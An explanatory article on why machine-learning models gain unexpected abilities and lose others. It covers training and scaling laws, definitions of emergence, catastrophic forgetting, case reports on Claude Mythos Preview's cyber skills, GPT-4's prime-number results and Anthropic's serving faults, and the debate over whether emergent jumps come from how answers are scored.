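# Why trained machine-learning models gain unexpected abilities and lose others

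## How models are trained, and what gaining or losing an ability means

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which an automatic procedure sets by running over data. Programmers write the procedure, but nobody enters the rules of grammar or arithmetic by hand. A language model that has learned to continue text can often also translate, add numbers or write computer code, and its developers usually discover this by testing it afterwards. A model may also stop doing things it did before when developers train it further or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Most of the evidence on both effects concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

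### From random numbers to a chatbot

A model's adjustable values are called its weights, or parameters. Large models have billions of them, and all of them start at random values. A number called the seed fixes those starting values and the order of the training data, so two runs with different seeds produce different models even when everything else is equal. Sometimes the difference is large. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, cite work on Atari games in which changing the seed alone made results hard to reproduce.

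Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss measures how bad that output was. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, 4.6 if it was 0.01, and zero if it was 1. The pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text.

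Gradient descent lowers the loss. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, with the step size set by the learning rate, and repeats with the next batch of text. The procedure doesn't refer to skills such as translation or arithmetic, which form because they help to predict text. It also doesn't protect what the weights could do earlier.

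During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who has these checkpoints can test them in sequence to find out when a skill appeared.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that alternately combine information across the tokens of a text and process each token by itself. Attention heads combine the information by computing, for each token, how much to draw from each earlier token. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* that one head may track grammatical structure and another the noun a pronoun refers to.

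Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is poorly suited to answering questions or following instructions. All later training is called post-training, and it has two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning continues gradient descent on example answers supplied from outside. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scorer rates them, and the update makes the better ones more likely. The scorer may be a second model that imitates human preferences, or a program that checks mathematical work and returns +1 or −1. Both forms usually change the weights set during pretraining, which also store the model's earlier skills.

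### Predictable loss, uneven skills

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the pretraining loss falls as a power law in each of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power, as long as the other two are not in short supply. The exponent for parameters was about 0.076, so each doubling of the model multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Such regularities are called scaling laws.

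Their advice on how to spend a budget did not hold up. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported that large models needed far more data than Kaplan's team had recommended. For the budget that had gone into Gopher, a DeepMind model of 280 billion parameters, the better choice was a model a quarter of the size on four times the data. The test of this was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which beat Gopher. The usual formula since then is

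L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E a floor that no model can get under because text itself is partly unpredictable. Van Duijn and colleagues give the fitted values as E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. Put Chinchilla's size and data into the formula and the loss comes out at about 1.94, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in seven for the right token. Limited size accounts for only 0.08 of that and limited data for 0.16. Doubling the parameters, with the same data, would lower the total to about 1.92.

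These are curves fitted to experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local empirical models whose slopes differ between regimes. They also describe well-tuned models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the law in models as small as 4 million parameters, where earlier researchers had found it unreliable. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings per model size, they saw no law, and with 16 it was still too noisy to estimate. It became visible with 64 and accurate with 256. Small models are very sensitive to choices such as the learning rate, so careless tuning can hide the trend.

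Individual abilities improve much less smoothly than the average loss. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion model got 8% right and the 175-billion model 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any one day. A large improvement in one ability can barely change the average loss. Suppose one token in a million of the training text is a digit in the answer to a sum, and the model's probability for the right digit rises from 0.1 to nearly 1. The loss on those tokens drops by about 2.3, but the average loss drops by only about 0.0000023, which is too little to see on the loss curve.

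Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance fell as the loss improved, went up and down, jumped, or showed too much noise or no trend at all. The 39% figure depends partly on how the experiments were set up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one team's models but followed a clean curve in another's, and the two teams had used different numbers of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no apparent trend across models with similar losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses.

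The loss still gives some information about a model's abilities. In their study of small models, Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with the same pretraining data and the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. A developer who can forecast a new model's loss can therefore predict which existing models it will resemble, unless its loss will be lower than that of any existing model.

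### What people mean by "emergent"

The word "emergent" covers at least three different claims about such models, and a good deal of argument comes from mixing them up.

In its broadest sense, "emergent" describes any ability that nobody designed into a model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this covers everything a neural network can do, because people design only its structure and training algorithm. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) notes that the word is also used loosely for anything a model learns implicitly during pretraining. This broad usage is fair, but it doesn't distinguish surprising abilities from any others.

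In a narrower use, which compares models of different sizes, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. Jason Wei and colleagues published essentially this definition in 2022. The phrase "emergent ability" is best kept for this use.

Other writers mean a sudden change within one training run. The best-known case is grokking, in which a small network learning modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) first memorises its training examples and fails on all others. After much more training on the same examples, it begins to get the unseen ones right. "Abrupt learning" is a clearer name for this kind of late, sudden improvement.

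Evidence that an ability is emergent is not evidence that models learn it abruptly. A graph of score against model size has one point for each finished model, so it doesn't show when the ability appeared during training. An ability could appear suddenly in every training run at every model size, which would make it abrupt but not emergent. An emergent ability could also develop slowly over months in the only model big enough to acquire it.

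Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would rather drop most of this usage. They argue that emergence, as the science of complex systems uses the term, doesn't have to be sudden but does require a new, coarser description that predicts the system without following its parts, as fluid dynamics describes water without tracking molecules. To call a language model's ability emergent, researchers would have to show such a reorganisation inside the network as well as an improved score. In their view, ordinary terms such as "learning" and "compression" cover most of what people have reported. This seems right as a point about vocabulary, but it leaves open whether the jumps are real and whether anyone could have predicted them.

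### Ability and performance

It is most useful here to define a model's ability as what it can do when prompted in the best way known. A test score measures performance, which can overstate or understate that ability. Linguists have drawn a similar line between competence and performance since Noam Chomsky's work of the 1960s. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who passes by cheating without knowing the subject, and another who knows it but fails from nerves. The paper also criticizes researchers for readily doubting that a language model's success reflects competence while seldom doubting that its failure reflects a lack of it. This habit harms the study of lost abilities, because a lower score after further training may mean only that the skill has become harder to elicit.

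*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes measuring competence by the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and performance by what it writes in reply to a prompt. For example, a tester can compare the probabilities of a grammatical sentence and a garbled one, or ask the model which is correct, and the two results may differ. The method requires access to the probabilities, and it suits grammar better than tasks such as a long programming job.

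The phrase "best known" matters because people keep finding better ways to ask. Tests can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, as CSET observes, so a measured ability is a lower bound. Reports of a model gaining an ability "after training" may therefore describe quite different events.

Sometimes a model seems to gain an ability because someone tries it for the first time, although the weights haven't changed. Ganguli and colleagues argue that the makers of a large model may not know about most of what it can do until an input happens to reveal it. Their example is *AI Dungeon*, a game whose developers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found they could steer it to any topic they liked.

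In other cases the weights also stay fixed, but people prompt the model in a new way. Telling a model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematics, because each step it writes becomes input for the steps that follow. Drawing out abilities like this, whether through prompts, tools or repeated attempts, is called elicitation. A model has a hidden ability when its weights already contain the mechanism for it but ordinary prompts do not bring it out.

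Developers can also train the model further, which changes its weights. An ability that appears afterward is not necessarily new, since a small amount of training can bring out something already there. Losses are similarly uncertain. "Forgetting" means that the model performs worse on a task after further training than it did before, whether the ability is gone or only hidden.

### Why new training can damage an old skill

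A model with two weights can show how forgetting can happen. Its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 and x2 are the inputs, and both weights start at zero. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. Gradient descent raises w1 to 1 but leaves w2 at zero, because x2 is zero and so w2 has no effect on the output. The weights are now (1, 0), which solves task A.

Task B has the input (1, 1) and the target 0. The output is 1, which is 1 too high. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope for each weight is the error times that weight's input. Both inputs are 1, so both weights have the same slope. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step gives (0.9, −0.1) and the next gives (0.82, −0.18). The two weights keep falling by equal amounts until they cancel at (0.5, −0.5). This solves task B but lowers the output on task A from 1 to 0.5.

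| Stage | Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| After training on B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A again | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B again | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| A solution to both | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The model could have done both tasks, since the weights (1, −1) solve them together. The order of training caused the damage. Training on B alone stops at the nearest weights that solve B, and B's loss has no term for A. If the trainer alternates between the tasks, the weights approach (1, −1), and the output on A after each round of B rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and so on.

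How much training on one task disturbs another depends on how much their inputs overlap. A single step on B changes the output on A by −η·e·(xA·xB), where η is the learning rate, e is the error on B (output minus target), and xA·xB is the sum of the products of the matching inputs. In the example, that sum is 1. If B's input had been (0, 1), the sum would have been 0, and training on B would not have changed the output on A. Overlap can also help. If training on A had stopped early, at weights (0.5, 0), and B's target had been 1, training on B would have moved the weights to (0.75, 0.25) and improved the output on A from 0.5 to 0.75. Such an improvement on an old task is called backward transfer.

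A real network has billions of weights and many layers, so the overlap between two tasks depends on what the network has learned and is hard to determine from the inputs. The basic hazard is the same. Psychologists reported severe forgetting, usually called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks as early as 1989, and Van Duijn and colleagues still list it among the open problems of language modelling.

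## Reports from released systems

The two-weight model is small enough to follow step by step, but the public usually can't tell whether a commercial system's weights have changed. The product people use combines the weights, the software that runs them and any instructions the developer adds to each request. A report that it has gained or lost an ability is therefore evidence about all three together. These reports still matter because they concern the largest and most heavily used models.

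### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its skill at breaking into software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the model found bugs in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack.

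In a technical blog post published with the model, Anthropic's testers called these skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and said that nobody had explicitly trained them. Others repeated the claim in a stronger form. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, omitted the word "explicitly" and said that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security-related tasks.

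How much the claim means depends on what was in the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes "a proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, followed by substantial post-training. Pretraining almost certainly included a good deal of the public internet's vulnerability databases, software patches with notes on what they fix, and write-ups of hacking competitions, which is consistent with Anthropic's wording. The claim is probably about post-training, and may mean that nobody gave the model hacking tasks and rewarded it for succeeding.

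Even then, ordinary programming tasks require similar skills. Many security flaws are bugs, and someone who repairs a bug has to work out which inputs make the program misbehave. An attacker has to work out much the same thing. Training on one task can improve performance on an overlapping one, as in the two-weight example, and repairing code surely overlaps a great deal with attacking it. So the skill can surprise the model's developers even though it is close to what they trained.

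Anthropic could test its explanation by training a second model without the security text, or without the debugging tasks, and comparing it with the original, but that would be very expensive. Outsiders can't run the test because they have neither the data nor the weights.

At least part of the reported gain in Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found a large lead over earlier Claude models on two new academic benchmarks, although they work with Anthropic and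 the company ran the Claude trials itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a step up, in a field that was already improving quickly.

If general progress produced the skill, models from other companies should acquire it too. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous abilities, told Axios that he expected this within 6 to 18 months. By June, Epoch AI had placed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead of the same trend, though behind Mythos Preview. This result fits Anthropic's explanation, but it would fit equally well if every developer had been adding security exercises to its training.

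The best-known precedent is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. It was trained only to predict the next token, yet it could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, it would continue with the French for the fourth, with no change to its weights. The developers were looking for this ability but had not written it into the training objective. GPT-3 may still have learned it from the data, because the web has many glossaries, lists and question-and-answer pages, where the best way to predict the next entry is to work out the pattern of the earlier ones. Saying that GPT-3 was "not trained for" this ability is therefore accurate about its objective but doubtful about its data, and the same is probably true of Mythos Preview.

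### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known report of a lost ability is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. One test asked whether a number such as 17077 was prime and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Fortune's *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem ...* (Confino, 2023) rounded these figures to 98% and 2%.

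All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes, or zero by always answering no, whether or not it could identify primes. Two Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), pointed this out within weeks in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and excluded numbers with a factor below 30 so that the last digit wouldn't reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 labelled nearly all of them prime, and the June version labelled nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default answer had changed.

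Chen and colleagues then revised their study and added 500 composites of their own. Their published breakdown of the answers gives these scores:

| Model | Primes right | Composites right | All 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

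GPT-4's score fell from 84% in March to 51%, but the 84% is no evidence that it could do more than check a number's last digit. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. Chen and colleagues drew their composites evenly from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of these are even or end in 5. Calling those numbers composite and all others prime would get every prime and 67% of the composites right, or 84% overall. That is almost exactly GPT-4's March score, though this doesn't prove that the model used this rule.

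The written working supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and judged the logic mostly sound and seven of the eight conclusions correct. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that in an answer from the same data, on the number 19997, the model listed every prime it needed to divide by, did none of the divisions and gave a result. They admit that doing the procedure and imitating it are not sharply distinct. A model might, for instance, write that each prime in turn is not a factor, without giving any remainders.

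GPT-4 clearly stopped writing out its working. Its average reply on the prime questions shrank from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June, as the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. The revised study also asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a short interval, a test on which a habit of saying yes or no can't explain the result. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. (13 is happy, because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1.) GPT-4's accuracy on this test fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its replies shrank from more than 2,000 characters to 10.

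Chen and colleagues also asked the happy-number questions without the instruction to think step by step. The March version got 27% right and the June version 32%, so the June version was no worse at answering directly. It had stopped writing out the steps that had made the March version so much better, which suggests that the prompt was failing to bring out an ability the June version still had. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that bringing out the capability took slightly different prompts.

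A third result did not hold up, for a more trivial reason. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that an automatic judge accepted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had become worse at following the instruction to produce only code, and had begun to add formatting marks that the judge could not run. When only the code was judged, the score rose from 52% to 70%, which suggests that the model had become better at programming.

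Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study did not show a loss of capability. They also argued that chatbots acquire their capabilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning brings those out or suppresses them, so capabilities should stay roughly constant from one update to the next. The prime-number data do not test this assumption, and fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the capabilities. OpenAI conceded in July 2023, in a statement that the Genetic Literacy Project quotes, that after an update "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

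### Worse answers from the same weights

Developers sometimes investigate complaints using information that outsiders don't have. Their published accounts, called post-mortems, show that answers can get noticeably worse even when the model's weights haven't changed.

Users of Claude began to complain in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the company's serving software, the programs that run the model's weights and turn their output into text.

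One fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. Then a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The system also tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed none.

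Another fault occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, and Thai or Chinese characters turned up in the middle of English answers.

The last fault was in how the serving software picked each token from the most probable ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method of finding those tokens. Under certain conditions, such as particular numbers of requests in a batch, the method could drop the most probable token, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. If the weights give the right token a probability of 0.9 and the method drops it, the software has to pick from tokens that shared the remaining 0.1, most of which will be wrong. A December 2024 patch for a related problem had been hiding this fault, and engineers discovered the fault when they removed the patch.

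Anthropic's evaluations did not detect any of this. The company attributes this to noisy tests and the fact that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The early stage would have been especially hard to catch. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, it lowers an average score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every affected request fails. On a test of 500 questions that a model usually gets 80% right, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 points.

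The next round of complaints, in the spring of 2026, had causes even further from the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the programming tool itself:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it acts, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that threw away the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour. The model carried on working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.
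- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages, which limited the text between actions to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on April 20.

Anthropic says that its API, which other people's software uses to access the models directly, was unaffected, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) adds that the model weights were also unaffected. Yet the first two changes left the model with less written reasoning to work from, and its answers got worse, much like GPT-4's in June 2023. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the model was retrained or a setting was lowered.

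OpenAI has had similar trouble with Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes an investigation during which the company moved its staff onto the same setup as its customers and ran extra tests across its combinations of hardware. Anthropic promised a similar step in 2026, after finding that many of its employees were not using the public version of Claude Code. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that the head of Codex admitted in May 2026 that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex for about two days. This is a second-hand blog report, so it deserves less weight than the developers' own accounts.

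### Causes that a case report cannot separate

A change in the weights is only one possible cause of such a report, and outsiders can rarely confirm it. Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Getting Worse?* (2023) reproduces a remark by James Zou, one of the three researchers behind the GPT-4 study: "These are black-box models." He and his colleagues did not know how the model or its training data had changed between March and June. Researchers who want to measure forgetting therefore use open models, whose weights they can download and test before and after training.

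A model with fixed weights can still behave differently if the serving software varies. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the 2025 faults affected each of them differently. Two testers who sent the same question to the same model on the same afternoon could have reached machines in different states. A tester would have to repeat each question many times over several days to detect the variation, and the results would not show its cause.

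Developers edit the standing instructions and default settings of their products, so prompts can change unnoticed. The tester's own prompt also affects the results. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts for both versions, which allows a clean comparison of performance. But a prompt that suited the March model may not have suited the June one, so the comparison is weaker evidence about ability.

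Reports can also change because users do. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a popular explanation for the complaints of 2023, that people notice more of a chatbot's limits the longer they use it. Reports of gains have the same problem. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, the two months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners. But Epoch AI points out that Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on such a budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that several AI tools had already scanned, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

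Developers and the press both influence which cases become widely known. Developers have good reason to publish a post-mortem when a problem came from a bug they have fixed. They have much less reason to announce that training made a new model worse at something, particularly if they have no remedy. Surprising gains make good announcements, and DeepLearning.AI saw "elements of a publicity stunt" in the launch of Mythos Preview. The study behind the headlines about GPT-4 and primes also found that GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions by more than 26 points, and that GPT-4's score on a test that required combining several facts rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, but neither result became well known. Nobody knows how many abilities appear or disappear without a report, so the reported cases cannot show how common either event is.

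## Comparing models of different sizes

Nobody outside the developer can separate a released system's weights from the product around them. A cleaner method is to train models of different sizes in roughly the same way and give them all the same test. Such comparisons led to the idea of emergent abilities, and later to the main argument against it.

### The evidence of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected previously published results from several teams that fit its definition of an emergent ability. For such an ability, scores stay at the level of guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level.

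The main examples of emergence came from OpenAI's GPT-3 (eight sizes), Google's LaMDA (13 sizes) and PaLM (three), and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla (four each). These models are long out of date, but much of the debate is still about their scores.

| Task | Family | Largest model near chance | Next model up, clearly above chance | Increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9 times |
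| Short arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 69 billion | 5 times |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 times |

The arithmetic test mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where random guessing would score about 25%. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed that test even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, which had the same basic design, passed once it was large enough.

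Neighbouring models in a family often differ enormously in size. The Gopher family had no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so its MMLU score could have jumped at any point in that range or risen gradually across it.

Many of the other examples came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. Its makers also proposed a number for how sudden an improvement is, which they called breakthroughness, and a companion number called linearity. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas:

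breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. I is the gap between the best and worst scores in the family, with a minus sign if the worst score belongs to the larger model. If six models score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 80%, four of the five steps are 1 point, so the median squared step is 1 and breakthroughness is 80/√1 = 80. The last step, of 76 points, raises the mean squared step to 1,156, so linearity is 80/√1,156 = 80/34, or about 2.4. If the six scores rose evenly from 0 to 80%, both measures would be 5.

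Breakthroughness is sensitive to small differences among the weak models, however. If they had improved by 0.1 points a step instead of 1, it would be 800 for what looks like the same jump. It also needs a fair number of models. A family of three, such as PaLM, has only two steps, so the median step is their average and the result can't exceed 2, however large the jump is.

Wei and colleagues compiled their own list by judgment. Two of them went through 210 BIG-bench tasks together and marked those on which models stayed near chance and then rose well above it, though they acknowledged that "near chance" is partly subjective. They found no clear pattern in the kinds of task that qualified. Arithmetic, one of the earliest examples, appeared less often than they had expected.

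### The metric objection

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in ability between smaller and larger models came from how researchers scored the answers.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" starts from the scaling laws. Suppose a model's loss on the tokens of an answer falls smoothly as models get bigger. The paper uses a power law as an illustration, but other smooth declines would do. The probability the model gives the right token is exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.

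Now suppose that the answer is several tokens long and that the tester gives credit only when every token is right. This is an all-or-nothing metric. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and a mistake on one token doesn't affect the others, the chance of a fully correct answer of L tokens is p^L. Mistakes aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede, but the approximation produces curves much like the published ones. For an answer of ten tokens it gives:

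| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

When the model's per-token accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80, a gain of 20 percentage points, its score rises by about 10 points. When per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, a gain of only 15 points, the score rises by 49. A tester who counted wrong tokens would see no dramatic change in either case.

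Small test sets make the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model that gets 0.6% of answers right has a 55% chance of getting none right on a test of 100 questions. The published graph then shows a zero, and readers conclude that the model can't do the task. If the developer has also trained only a few large models, the line goes from zero to a high score between one model and the next.

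Multiple-choice tests need a different version of the argument, since the answer may be a single letter. The usual score gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability. With two options, a rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from zero to full marks. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between that probability and 1, would improve only from 0.26 to 0.24. This part of the argument seems weaker, because the average score jumps only if many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size. Questions differ in difficulty, and if they switch at different sizes, the average will rise gradually even though each question is scored all-or-nothing.

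Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing scoring, the models showed the familiar jump in performance on answers of four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, performance improved steadily with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score.

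Their second test used BIG-bench, where they took breakthroughness as a first sign of emergence. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any breakthroughness. In the list that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the emergent cases used one of two metrics, exact match with the target text or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those metrics. If most tasks do, then most emergent tasks will too, whatever the cause. As a more direct check, they used the Brier score to rescore the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump, and the jumps disappeared.

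They also warned about the number of chances to find a jump. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, so a few sudden rises are likely to turn up by luck. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, though the product is nearer 88,000.)

Finally, the researchers produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. One experiment used autoencoders, small networks that squeeze a picture through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the skill all at once. They got similar results with networks that classify handwritten digits and characters, when they gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. These experiments prove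 that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps reported in language models.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper more cautiously says that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Replies to the objection

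One reply is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that somebody who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful, and any partial credit would be arbitrary. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on a computer science blog, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows smoothly with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Long reasoning is like a row of many hurdles, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

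This doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic. The disagreement is mostly about what to call an ability, and Berti and colleagues raise the open question of whether something that looks emergent under a yes-or-no score but smooth under a finer one should still count as emergent. If the ability is "adding four-digit numbers correctly", a model that succeeds 6 times in 1,000 barely has it, and one that succeeds 900 times in 1,000 has it. That change is real, and "mirage" is a misleading word for it. Given the objection, though, we can't infer a sudden change inside the models from a sudden rise in the score.

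Another reply is that some jumps remain when the metric is continuous. Wei and colleagues had checked this in 2022 on six BIG-bench tasks. The loss on the right answers fell even among the small LaMDA models whose scores were no better than chance, which supports the objection. But on three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss also began to fall faster at the model size where the score rose sharply. This change was large for the task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

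They also tried metrics that give partial credit, and still saw jumps at the same sizes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one of those metrics was BLEU, which compares runs of one to four words with a reference answer and multiplies the results, so the score is zero if no four-word run matches. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU and another common metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, can fall sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly, a problem that the bend in the loss doesn't have.

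*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. This result and the disappearing jumps in LaMDA can both be right, because they used different tasks and horizontal axes. Together they suggest that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not others.

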